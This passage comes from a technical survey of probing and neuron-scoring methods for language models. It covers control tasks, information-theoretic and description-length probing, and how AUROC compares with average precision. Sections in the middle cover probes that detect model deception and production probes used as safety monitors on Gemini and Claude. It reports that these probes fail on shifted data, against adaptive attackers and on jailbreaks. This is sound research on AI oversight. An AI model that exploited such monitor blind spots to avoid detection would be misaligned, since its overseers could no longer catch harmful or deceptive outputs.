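Their control task relies on the same words appearing in training and testing, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes the method more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. Assigning a random label to each sentence in a concept dataset tells a researcher very little. Every sentence is different, so a probe cannot predict the random label of an unseen sentence. Its control accuracy falls to about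 50 per cent, and selectivity then measures only accuracy above chance. The random labels have to be attached to something that recurs. If the negatives for "bird" come from sentences about 200 other concepts, the researcher could give half of those concepts the label 1 at random, keep that label for all their sentences, and test whether the probe can learn the arbitrary grouping. If it can, it could also have learned "bird" by memorising a list of topics.

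*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run of the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score above chance by detecting only a state's position. One control measures how well a probe can read position by giving all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

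Not everyone accepts selectivity as a guide to choosing a probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag it saw for a word in training and otherwise guesses the most common tag. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes with prompts scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested that it was the best. The control task requires the identity of the word, which the representation contains, so a high control score may partly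 reflect the representation and not only the probe.

A high control score is best treated as a warning, which is more serious if memorising words could also solve the real task. In a "bird" dataset where every positive example contains the word "bird", memorising that word could solve the task completely.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic objection, which concerns what a probe could measure even if it worked perfectly. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

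I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. No one can compute the second term directly, but a trained probe gives an upper limit for it, namely the probe's average loss on new data, measured in bits. Call that loss H_q. Then

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

The better the probe predicts, the closer this bound comes to the true value. The best available probe, however complex, therefore gives the best estimate of how much information a layer contains. This contradicts the usual preference for simple probes. In these terms, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe has read the property from the representation or learned the task itself.

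A model computes its representations R from the sentence S alone, and processing data cannot add information about a label T. The information the representations carry about the label, I(T; R), can therefore be no larger than I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues then assume that the model never gives the same vector to two different words in context. If so, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, and the two quantities are equal. Under this assumption, BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. The same holds for any layer that meets the assumption, even in a network with random weights. Pooling the vectors may lose information but cannot add any. A perfect probe for "bird" would therefore measure how well sentences determine the label, and the researcher would learn nothing about GPT-2 from it.

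Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They trained deep MLP probes for part of speech on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with similar probes on fastText vectors, which ignore context. BERT gave the higher estimate of information about part of speech in only five languages. In English its estimate was 0.16 bits higher, against a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. In theory BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because anyone with BERT's vectors could work out the word and look up its fastText vector. In practice a probe cannot learn that lookup from limited data. So representations differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, say that ease of extraction needs a proper definition, and leave that definition to others.

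### Measuring ease with description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send someone the labels. Alice has the hidden representations and the labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice could send each label separately, using log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels, so 600 yes-or-no "bird" labels would take 600 bits. If the representations make the labels predictable, she can use a probe to send them in fewer bits, but Bob needs the probe too, which adds to the total.

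In one version, which they call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels at full price, and then both of them train the same probe on those examples. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.95 costs 0.07 bits, and one to which it gave 0.5 costs a full bit. Suppose that ten sentences are enough to train a bird probe that then gives each correct label a probability of 0.95. The 600 labels would cost about 54 bits. If the probe could only memorise, they would cost close to 600. A second version, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights as well as for its errors, and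 gave similar results.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the tagging tasks of Hewitt and Liang, with a large MLP probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, accuracy was 93.7 per cent for real tags and 96.3 per cent for random ones, which would suggest that the layer encoded the random tags better. Under the variational code, the real tags took 163 kilobits and the random ones 267. On the next layer up, they took 85 and 470 kilobits. When they repeated the experiment with ten probe sizes, accuracy on the lowest layer was higher for the random tags in eight cases, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by description length did not.

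This meets the objection reasonably well. Two layers may contain the same information but differ in how much data or how large a probe it takes to extract it, and description length measures that difference. It does not protect against a bad dataset. If the positives and negatives differ in format, the labels will take very few bits to send whether or not the layer represents birds. Some evidence suggests that models also rely on properties that are easy to extract. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that a model's predictions agreed more often with properties that had shorter codes.

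### How much data a probe needs

The amount of labelled data a probing study needs depends mostly on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured this by drawing samples of different sizes from the tasks of Conneau and colleagues. They estimated power, the probability that a statistical test will detect a difference that exists, and used the common threshold of 0.8.

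In one case they compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by briefly training it on scrambled text. The two differed by around 13 points on detecting swapped words, and 256 test sentences were enough to show it. BERT and averaged GloVe vectors differed by only about 3 points on telling past from present tense, and 1,024 test sentences were too few to show this difference, but 4,096 were enough. Logistic regression and a small MLP, trained on the same BERT vectors to detect swapped words, differed by one or two points, and even 16,384 test sentences did not separate them reliably. A study of 1,000 sentences per concept can therefore show that a layer encodes "bird", but not that layer 20 encodes it slightly better than layer 21.

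Zhu and colleagues also offer a formula for the number of training examples, but their measured results are a better guide. For the comparison of BERT with GloVe, the formula gave anything from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot sample. It also uses the wrong number of possible probes. A linear probe with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32(D+1)) possible settings, but the formula uses 2^32 × (D + 1). With the right count, the recommended numbers of examples would be hundreds of times larger.

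A smaller training set can be an advantage. When Hewitt and Liang cut the number of training sentences from about 40,000 to 4,000 or 400, selectivity on parts of speech rose, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. On grammatical dependencies, though, the smaller sets greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. More recent work on large models also suggests that probes need little training data, including the finding mentioned earlier that a handful of positive examples can be enough. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences for Anthropic's Claude models, a linear probe trained on about a quarter of the available conversations did as well as one trained on more.

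### Probes for deception

Since 2025, much of the research has been about properties that matter for safety, such as whether a model is lying or a user is asking for something harmful. Reported scores are often close to perfect on data similar to the training set and much lower on other data.

*Rift* (2026) collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A logistic regression probe trained on one subject and tested on another reached an AUROC of 1.000 for every pairing. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the prompt template rather than a general signal for lying, because the lies in all three subjects came from the same template. Testing across subjects cannot rule this out. That would require lies elicited in another way.

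*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five probes trained on pairs of conversations. Each pair had identical answers but different instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. Three of the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the same kind. On two other datasets pooled together, the best reached 0.722. In one of these datasets, the context again determined whether an answer was deceptive, and the best probe scored 0.992. In the other, where the model played a role, deception depended on the content of the answer, and no probe scored above 0.706. A probe that had learned to detect an instruction to deceive would produce this pattern. Model size may also matter, since a probe from the safety organisation Apollo Research had scored 0.964 on the same role-playing data with a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.

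Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, puts more of the blame on narrow training data. Probes that scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks failed when the style of the text changed. After training on varied styles, they averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data, in both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, and the larger model's apparent disadvantage under standard training disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone who can list how new text will differ from the training text. However, a change of style is milder than the move from instructed lies to role-play, and Kumar's result does not show that training on varied styles would help with that move.

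A probe should also outperform methods that don't need one. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes for hallucinations (confident false statements) and found that, in every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected errors at least as well as the probe. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could flag errors before the model had written anything. For a concept such as "bird", the corresponding baseline is the keyword score from the checklist in the previous section.

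### Probes as monitors in deployed models

A company that wants to block dangerous requests needs a probe that keeps predicting accurately on real traffic and adds little compute. The added compute is very small because the model already computes the activations to answer the request. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information the probe detects, or whether that information sits in one unit or a thousand.

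*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The negative examples included ordinary requests and "hard negatives", such as legitimate work on computer security, which closely resembles an attack. Every test set had a different distribution from the training and validation data.

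The main difficulty was long inputs. Training on them raised the cost more than tenfold, so Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs, and existing probe designs then failed on long ones. One reason is that mean pooling dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a 10,000-token document contains a 50-token harmful passage whose tokens each score +5, while every other token scores −1. The average is −0.97, so the probe lets the document through. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with designs based on the strongest local evidence. One takes the highest token score from each of several learned scoring directions and adds them up. Another computes a weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Because longer texts offer more chances of a high score by accident, taking a maximum can cause false alarms, so they also measured false alarms on long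 samples of ordinary traffic.

Kramár and colleagues' best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system, in which the probe decides when its score is very high or very low and passes uncertain cases to a language model, had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. In one configuration, the language model handled 8 per cent of requests. Google has since put probes based on this work into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and conversations of several turns also still caused errors.

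*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar arrangement for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe takes activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 as input. With thresholds set so that the system refused 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe and a small separate classifier together could resist attacks better than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The combination works partly because a probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers are.

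## Scoring every unit as a classifier, with no training

Fitting a probe means learning a weight for each activation. Suau and colleagues expected that, among several hundred thousand units, some would already separate sentences that contain a concept from those that don't, so they tested every unit against the labels and kept the best. They had to decide which units to include and how to reduce a unit's activations over a sentence to one number. Both choices affect which units a researcher finds, and later studies have changed them.

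### From sentences to a ranked list of units

For each concept, the search has five steps.

1. Run every labelled sentence through the frozen model, meaning that no weight changes.
2. Record the output of each chosen linear step at every token. For sentence i, unit m gives one activation z(m, i, t) per token t.
3. Keep only the largest, u(m, i) = maxₜ z(m, i, t). Skip the padding tokens, which fill up short sentences so that the model can process several sentences at once.
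4. Treat the values u(m, i) as unit m's scores for the sentences, and compute its average precision against the labels.
5. Sort all units from the highest average precision to the lowest.

GPT-2 Large has 414,720 units across the four linear steps. Step A has 3D units per layer because it produces a query, a key and a value for each token. Step B has 4D, and the projection steps Aproj and Bproj have D each.

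The researcher then either takes the first k units on the list or keeps every unit above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, Suau and colleagues found a median of 7 expert units per sense concept among the 221,184 units in RoBERTa-Large.

### Average precision by hand

Suppose that 4 sentences are about birds and 6 are about other things, and that one unit ranks them like this:

| Rank | Largest activation | About birds? | Bird sentences so far | Precision at this rank |
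|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | yes | 1 | 1/1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | yes | 2 | 2/2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | no | 2 | |
| 4 | 5.1 | yes | 3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | no | 3 | |
| 6 | 2.9 | no | 3 | |
| 7 | 2.2 | yes | 4 | 4/7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | no | 4 | |
| 9 | 0.8 | no | 4 | |
| 10 | −0.4 | no | 4 | |

Precision at a given rank is the share of bird sentences among all sentences down to that rank. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks where a bird sentence occurs:

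AP = (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 ≈ 0.83.

The score depends only on the order of the sentences, so it would be the same if the top activation were 790 instead of 7.9. Changes near the top of the ranking affect the score more than changes near the bottom. Swapping the sentences at ranks 3 and 4 would raise it to 0.89, while moving the last bird sentence from rank 7 to rank 10 would lower it only to 0.79.

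The chance level for a large dataset is the share of positives, here 0.4. It is higher for very small datasets, and random orderings of these ten sentences would score about 0.53 on average.

### What the maximum keeps and loses

The maximum over tokens gives one score for a sentence of any length, and it suits concepts that one or two words reveal. A bird unit may be active only at "heron". The maximum keeps that value, whereas an average over twenty tokens would shrink it to a twentieth.

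Three invented units, each reading a sentence of five tokens, show what the choice of pooling does:

| Activations | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 0, −8, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |

The maximum gives more weight to one strong token than to a steady signal through the whole sentence, and the mean does the opposite. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) used the mean in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* when they adapted the method to find language-specific units, because they wanted units that stay active across a whole text.

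The activation of the unit in the bottom row drops sharply at one word, but taking the maximum discards the drop. The unit scores 0, the same as for a sentence in which it did not respond, so reversing the ranking afterwards cannot recover the difference. To detect such units, a researcher would also have to pool the negated activations, which doubles the number of candidates in GPT-2 Large to 829,440.

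Mean pooling preserves drops in a unit's activation, and Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 units with the lowest average precision for each language along with the 1,000 highest. When they fixed both groups at values typical of the target language, BLOOM-1.7B wrote in that language 92.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 55.0 per cent when they fixed only the highest group. But average precision gives units whose activation drops on positive texts a narrow range of scores. A sixth of the texts were positive, so chance was about 0.17, and a unit that ranked every positive text last would still have scored about 0.09. Negating the activations and scoring again would put these units on the same scale as units whose activation rises.

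The maximum also discards the position of the peak. A unit that peaks at "nest" can get the same score as one that peaks at "bird". Researchers can easily save the position of each maximum and read the words that occur there.

### Which numbers count as units

Some nonlinear functions turn every negative number into zero, which would leave many sentences tied. Reading step B before applying such a function therefore preserves more of the ranking.

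There is less agreement on which layers to read. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) reads only the linear steps outside the attention blocks. It attributes the same choice to the earlier work on inducing concepts, but that work's appendix lists the attention steps A and Aproj among the layers analysed. Leaving these out would leave 230,400 units in GPT-2 Large. A reader therefore has to check which layers each paper includes before comparing counts or percentages of expert units across papers.

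Newer models such as Llama and Mistral use a gated feed-forward block, whose units can be counted in more than one way. Two expanding steps process the same vector in parallel, and the model applies a nonlinear function to one result and multiplies it by the other, number by number. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) treats each product as one neuron in LLaMA3-8B and similar models. Kojima and colleagues report 1,359,872 units for Llama 2 7B, which matches a count of all seven linear steps in each of 32 layers, with the two factors of every product counted separately. The two conventions can disagree about a concept. One factor may be high for every bird sentence while the other is close to zero, so the product adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

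### What the search costs

Suau and colleagues estimate that scoring every unit in GPT-2 takes about 37 seconds per concept. Running 1,500 sentences of 128 tokens through the model takes 24 seconds on one GPU, and computing average precision for all units takes another 13 seconds on a CPU. Without a GPU, the total is 113 seconds. For comparison, they estimate that fine-tuning GPT-2 on 40,000 sentences takes about 15 minutes for each pass through the data.

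In 2020 they also estimated that running all 1,641 concepts through BERT-base would take 6.15 hours on one GPU, or 45 minutes on eight. They compared this with fine-tuning a model on a series of downstream tasks, the usual way to evaluate one at the time. One run on SQuAD 1.1, a question-answering benchmark, took 24 minutes, so the concept set takes about as long as 15 such runs.

Suau and colleagues argue that their method still takes less compute than evaluating a model on both versions of SQuAD and on GLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding datasets, because every task needs several runs to tune the settings and establish statistical significance. The argument depends on those repeated runs. If each of the twelve tasks took 24 minutes, one run of each would take 4.8 hours, less than the 6.15 hours of scoring. That figure covers only running the sentences through the model. At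 13 seconds per concept, computing the average precisions would add nearly six hours of CPU time, though a researcher can divide this work among machines too.

Skipping training saves little compute, because a trained probe needs the same pass through the model and fitting a logistic regression to a thousand vectors usually takes seconds. With either method, researchers can save far more by using the positives for other concepts as negatives. For 1,000 concepts with 400 positives each, that takes 400,000 sentences, compared with 1.4 million if each concept also had 1,000 separate negatives.

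### What "no training" means

The method fits no weights, but it still uses the labels to choose the best of 414,720 units, each a ready-made classifier. Identifying one unit takes about 19 bits, while the 1,281 parameters of a linear probe on GPT-2 Large take about 41,000 bits at 32 bits each. Choosing a unit therefore gives far less capacity to memorise the dataset than training a probe.

Direct scoring can still benefit from luck. If every unit ranked the ten sentences in the worked example at random, about 2,000 of the 414,720 units would put all four bird sentences at the top. With 1,500 sentences, a perfect score by chance is practically impossible, but the top unit's score will tend to be somewhat too high unless the researcher measures it again on new sentences.

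Suau and colleagues suggest that some concepts may need more than one unit. Homographs are an example, since the best single units for them often scored poorly. In their follow-up paper, they add that taking the top k units from the list treats the units as independent. Twenty units that respond to the same word could fill the top of the list, although the last nineteen add little to the first. Suau and colleagues think that studying units jointly might also make it possible to capture abstract concepts such as poetry or formal style. They also note that the method depends on the quality of the sentences.

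### Units for particular languages

Researchers have used this search most often to study how one model handles many languages. Kojima and colleagues took 500 texts in each of six languages, and for each language used the 2,500 texts in the other five as negatives. The texts in every language came from the same two multilingual datasets, so topic was a weaker cue than it is in OneSeC. The team tested eight models from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 families, and left out the input and output layers, which deal with the characters of particular languages.

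The units with the highest and lowest average precision were mostly in the first and last few layers, and those with middling scores were in the middle layers. Kojima and colleagues infer that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and that the last layers convert it back. In XGLM-564M, any two languages shared between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 units, which is under 5 per cent. Two random sets of that size would share about 18, so the languages' sets are largely separate but overlap more than expected by chance.

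Others have built on this result. *NeuronMoE* (2026) uses the number of language units in each layer to decide where a model needs extra capacity, so a layer with 342 units gets more than a layer with 7. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) applies mean pooling and average precision to texts that mix two languages. The pattern across layers may not hold for every model. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that in instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, the language units are mainly in the final layers.

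Many studies now replace average precision with an entropy score. They record how often a unit's activation is positive in each language, rescale these frequencies to sum to one, and compute their entropy, which is zero if the unit is active in only one language. The score does not depend on how strong the activations are. A unit can also have a perfect score of zero while rarely being active. For example, a unit that is positive on 2 per cent of French tokens and on no tokens in other languages has a perfect score, although it would be inactive throughout about two thirds of twenty-token French sentences.

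The entropy score also ignores differences among negative values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of a unit's activations in different languages, including negative values. Disabling the units it selected harmed performance in the target language up to 4.9 times as much per unit, while performance in other languages held up. Tezuka and Inoue address the same problem with a correlation ratio, which measures how far a unit's activation differs between languages in either direction.

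Tezuka and Inoue also found units that a search of this kind would miss. The output of these units moves a sentence's hidden representation from the region for its own language towards a region that all languages share. When they switched off the top 1,000 of these units in LLaMA3-8B, 0.2 per cent of the total, the model's representations of an English sentence and its translation were barely more alike than those of unrelated sentences. Yet the units were not specific to Dutch, Korean or Italian. Their correlation ratios for these languages were only 0.03 to 0.05, below the 0.1 that Tezuka and Inoue take as a sign of any correlation.

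A neuron can also identify a concept without controlling the model's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats the positive and negative values of each neuron as separate detectors. In a task on antonyms in several languages, the negative side of one neuron in layer 31 identified Arabic with an AUROC of 1.000, but no single neuron controlled the output language. *CRANE* (2026) selects neurons by their relevance to the model's output because a model may not need a neuron that merely correlates with a language.

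### Toxicity, culture and personality

In 2024, Suau and colleagues searched for toxic-language units in models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia. They scored each unit by AUROC instead of average precision and counted every unit above 0.5 as an expert. A unit that ranks comments at random has an even chance of passing that threshold, so it is a much weaker criterion than an average precision of 0.95.

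*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) extended the search to models that process images and text together, taking each unit's maximum over image and text tokens. Its dataset has 2,163 pairs, each with a toxic reply to an image and a safe rewrite of that reply. In a model such as LLaVA, which processes the image first, a unit that peaks on the image has the same maximum for both replies. The search therefore favours units that respond to the wording of the replies and may miss units that respond to a harmful picture.

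Two studies of culture use a fixed quota. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) takes the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy for each culture in models including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. It then sets aside those that also respond to the language, because a text about Japanese culture is often in Japanese. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses a quota of 1 per cent to compare several scores, with randomly chosen neurons as a baseline. Unlike a high threshold, which can return no units, a quota always returns some, even when none are specialised.

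In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used average precision to look for units in Llama 3 8B that correspond to the Big Five personality traits. They scored units on the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, with only 12 positives per trait, so chance affects the scores more than it would with hundreds of sentences. They also read each unit only at the last token of a prompt that told the model to name the trait, so a unit could score highly by tracking the label the model was about to produce. The top 1,000 units for each trait clustered in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, and different traits shared far fewer units than they would if the units were chosen at random. This low overlap is partly a result of the design, because the positives for one trait are negatives for the other four.

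The layers where expert units are found can also change with the threshold. In Pythia 12B, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the number of expert units in the feed-forward blocks generally rose with depth when they counted every unit with an average precision above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, more of the units were in earlier layers, as Suau and colleagues had found in 2020.

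## Choosing the score and ruling out false detectors

A search over units always returns a ranked list, even for a concept that no unit detects. To judge the top unit, a researcher needs to know what the score measures and how high a unit unrelated to the concept could score.

### Four scores for the same unit

The ten-sentence example in the previous section had four bird sentences and six others, and the unit's average precision was 0.83. To compute AUROC, we pair each bird sentence with each of the others and find the fraction of pairs in which the unit is more active on the bird sentence. This is true of 20 of the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, so the unit's AUROC is 20/24, which is coincidentally also about 0.83.

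The difference in mean activation is simpler still. The unit averages 5.4 on the bird sentences and 2.35 on the others, a difference of 3.05. Correlation (Pearson's r between the activations and the labels, coded as 1 and 0) adjusts that difference for the unit's own spread:

r = (mean₊ − mean₋) × √(p(1 − p)) / s

Here p is the share of positive sentences and s is the standard deviation of the unit's activations over all sentences. In the example r is 0.59.

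AUROC and AP depend only on how the activations order the sentences, while the mean difference and correlation also depend on the size of the activations. If the top activation were 790 instead of 7.9, the mean difference would rise to 199, and the correlation would fall to 0.41 because the one extreme value greatly increases s. The mean difference is a poor way to rank units against each other, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten also multiplies its mean difference by ten, but leaves its correlation unchanged.

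### When AUROC and average precision disagree

Suppose a dataset has 100 bird sentences and 10,000 others, and one unit ranks 100 of the others above every bird sentence and the rest below. Each bird sentence outranks 99 per cent of the others, so the AUROC is 0.99. But precision is only 1/101 at the first bird sentence and 100/200 at the last, and the average precision (AP) over all the bird sentences is 0.31. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing scores for image analysis, contains a similar simulated case, with an AUROC of 0.95 and an AP of 0.32.

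The gap comes from the share of positives. With 100 bird sentences and 100 others, if one of the others ranks above all the bird sentences, the AUROC is again 0.99 but the AP is 0.96.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both scores in terms of the same quantity. (AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is another name for AP.) Take each positive sentence's score t in turn, and let FPR(t) be the share of negatives that score above it. Then

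AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AP = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all sentences scoring at or above t].

In the example, FPR(t) is 0.01 for every bird sentence. AP divides this by the fraction of all sentences that score that high, which is only 0.01 to 0.02, so a small error rate becomes a large penalty.

McDermott and colleagues also proved that swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AP more near the top. In the ten-sentence example, swapping the sentences at ranks 3 and 4 adds 0.042 to AUROC and 0.063 to AP. Swapping those at ranks 6 and 7 also adds 0.042 to AUROC, but only 0.024 to AP.

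McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of score should depend on which mistakes matter. They reject the view, held by many researchers, that AP is simply better when positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often made this claim without a citation or credited it to papers that do not argue it. They also show that AP can favour whichever subgroup has more positives. In a simulation where 5 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another were positive, choosing changes to a model by AP improved the ranking mainly within the first group, and in one version worsened it within the second. A concept dataset that combines encyclopaedia entries, many of them about birds, with dialogue that rarely mentions birds could have the same problem. The unit with the highest AP might work well only on encyclopaedia entries.

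*Resolving power* (2023) notes that the two scores rank two classifiers the same way whenever one classifier's curve lies above the other's throughout. They can disagree only when the curves cross, and AP then favours the classifier that does better at the top of the ranking. AP's drawback is that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small or positives are rare.

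The top of the ranking matters in unit scoring because a researcher who calls something a bird unit is mostly making a claim about the sentences where it is most active. But precision on a concept dataset depends on the share of positives, which the researcher chose. Suppose a unit exceeds some threshold on 90 per cent of bird sentences and 1 per cent of others. In a dataset of 400 bird sentences and 1,000 others, 97 per cent of the sentences above the threshold are about birds. In ordinary text where one sentence in a thousand is about birds, only 8 per cent are.

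### Chance levels and thresholds

A unit that ranks sentences at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 in any dataset, but its expected AP depends on the share of positives. With 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, the expected AP is 0.29.

Fedzechkina and colleagues used those numbers and counted units above thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. They describe 0.5 as the level above which a unit classifies better than chance, and as the line between positive and negative association with a concept. That would be right for AUROC, but for AP a unit scoring between 0.29 and 0.5 is also positively associated with the concept. If activations follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AP of 0.5 in this dataset corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, so the threshold is moderately demanding. This changes the description of the units in their expert sets, but does not undermine their finding that overlap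 between the sets follows human judgements of similarity.

They did use the same numbers of sentences for every concept, so a given threshold was equally strict throughout. In the 2020 collection the numbers varied, so chance could be as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.91. A threshold of 0.95 would be very strict for a concept at the low end and easy to reach for one at the high end. This variation also makes the low homograph scores harder to interpret. The score of 0.4088 for the two meanings of "inspiration" is poor if the two sets were about equal in size, but fairly good if positives made up a tenth of the sentences.

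A researcher can rescale AP as (AP − p)/(1 − p), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking, but the scores in between still depend on p. The two units with an AUROC of 0.99 in the examples above would have rescaled scores of 0.30 and 0.92. It is safer to use the same p for every concept.

Suau and colleagues switched from AP to AUROC for this reason in their 2024 work on toxicity. Their method adjusts every unit that scores above chance, so it needed a score with a fixed chance level, and the chance level for AP on their dataset was 0.2. To check whether the switch affected which units scored highest, they ranked the units of MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, by each score and turned off more and more of them from the top. The two rankings gave similar trade-offs between less toxic output and worse language modelling. The result is reassuring, but it covers one concept and one model.

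### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a unit, using their NeuronEval framework. They took units paired with concepts that fit them and corrupted the labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removed the label from a random half of the positives, to imitate a concept that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets. The extra-labels test added the label to random negatives until the number of positives had doubled, to imitate a concept that is too broad, such as "animal". A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units in every test.

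Five scores passed, including correlation and one called AUPRC, which is not the AP used to find expert units. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict and the concept label as the prediction, so their "precision" is the share of concept inputs on which the unit is active. Someone using the unit as a classifier would call this recall. Their "inverse" scores are the ones that match unit scoring. Inverse AUC, for example, measures how often the unit is more active on a positive input than on a negative one, which is the unit's AUROC.

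| Score in unit scoring | Name in NeuronEval | Missing labels: units whose score fell | Extra labels: units whose score fell | Known units, average of ten settings | Known units, GPT-2 Small | Known units, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Difference in means | MAD | 60% | 99% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
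| Correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last three columns come from a separate test on units whose function is known, such as GPT-2's output units, each of which predicts one token. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit against every concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect result is 1, and random guessing gives a result near 0. Correlation did best overall.

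AUROC fails the missing-labels test only when concepts are rare. For an ideal unit, active on exactly the positive inputs, losing half the positive labels lowers AUROC by p / (2(2 − p)), where p is the original share of positives. The drop is 0.08 with 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, but only 0.0003 if one input in a thousand is positive, which is too small to count. AP was borderline because it hardly falls in the extra-labels test when concepts are very common. If almost half the inputs are positive, doubling the positive labels makes nearly every input positive, so the chance level rises almost to 1. For an ideal unit, AP falls by 0.5 − p, or 0.21 for the same 1,400 sentences. Neither failure would occur at the proportions researchers normally use for unit scoring.

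A unit that responds to all animals can have a high AUROC for "bird" if only a few of the negatives are about other animals. This leniency is sometimes useful when negatives are mislabelled. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated datasets contain negatives that do include the concept, and these affect AUROC less than AP. The perfect dog unit in the earlier example lost AP when the partly mislabelled set of negatives doubled in size, but its AUROC would be 0.985 at either size.

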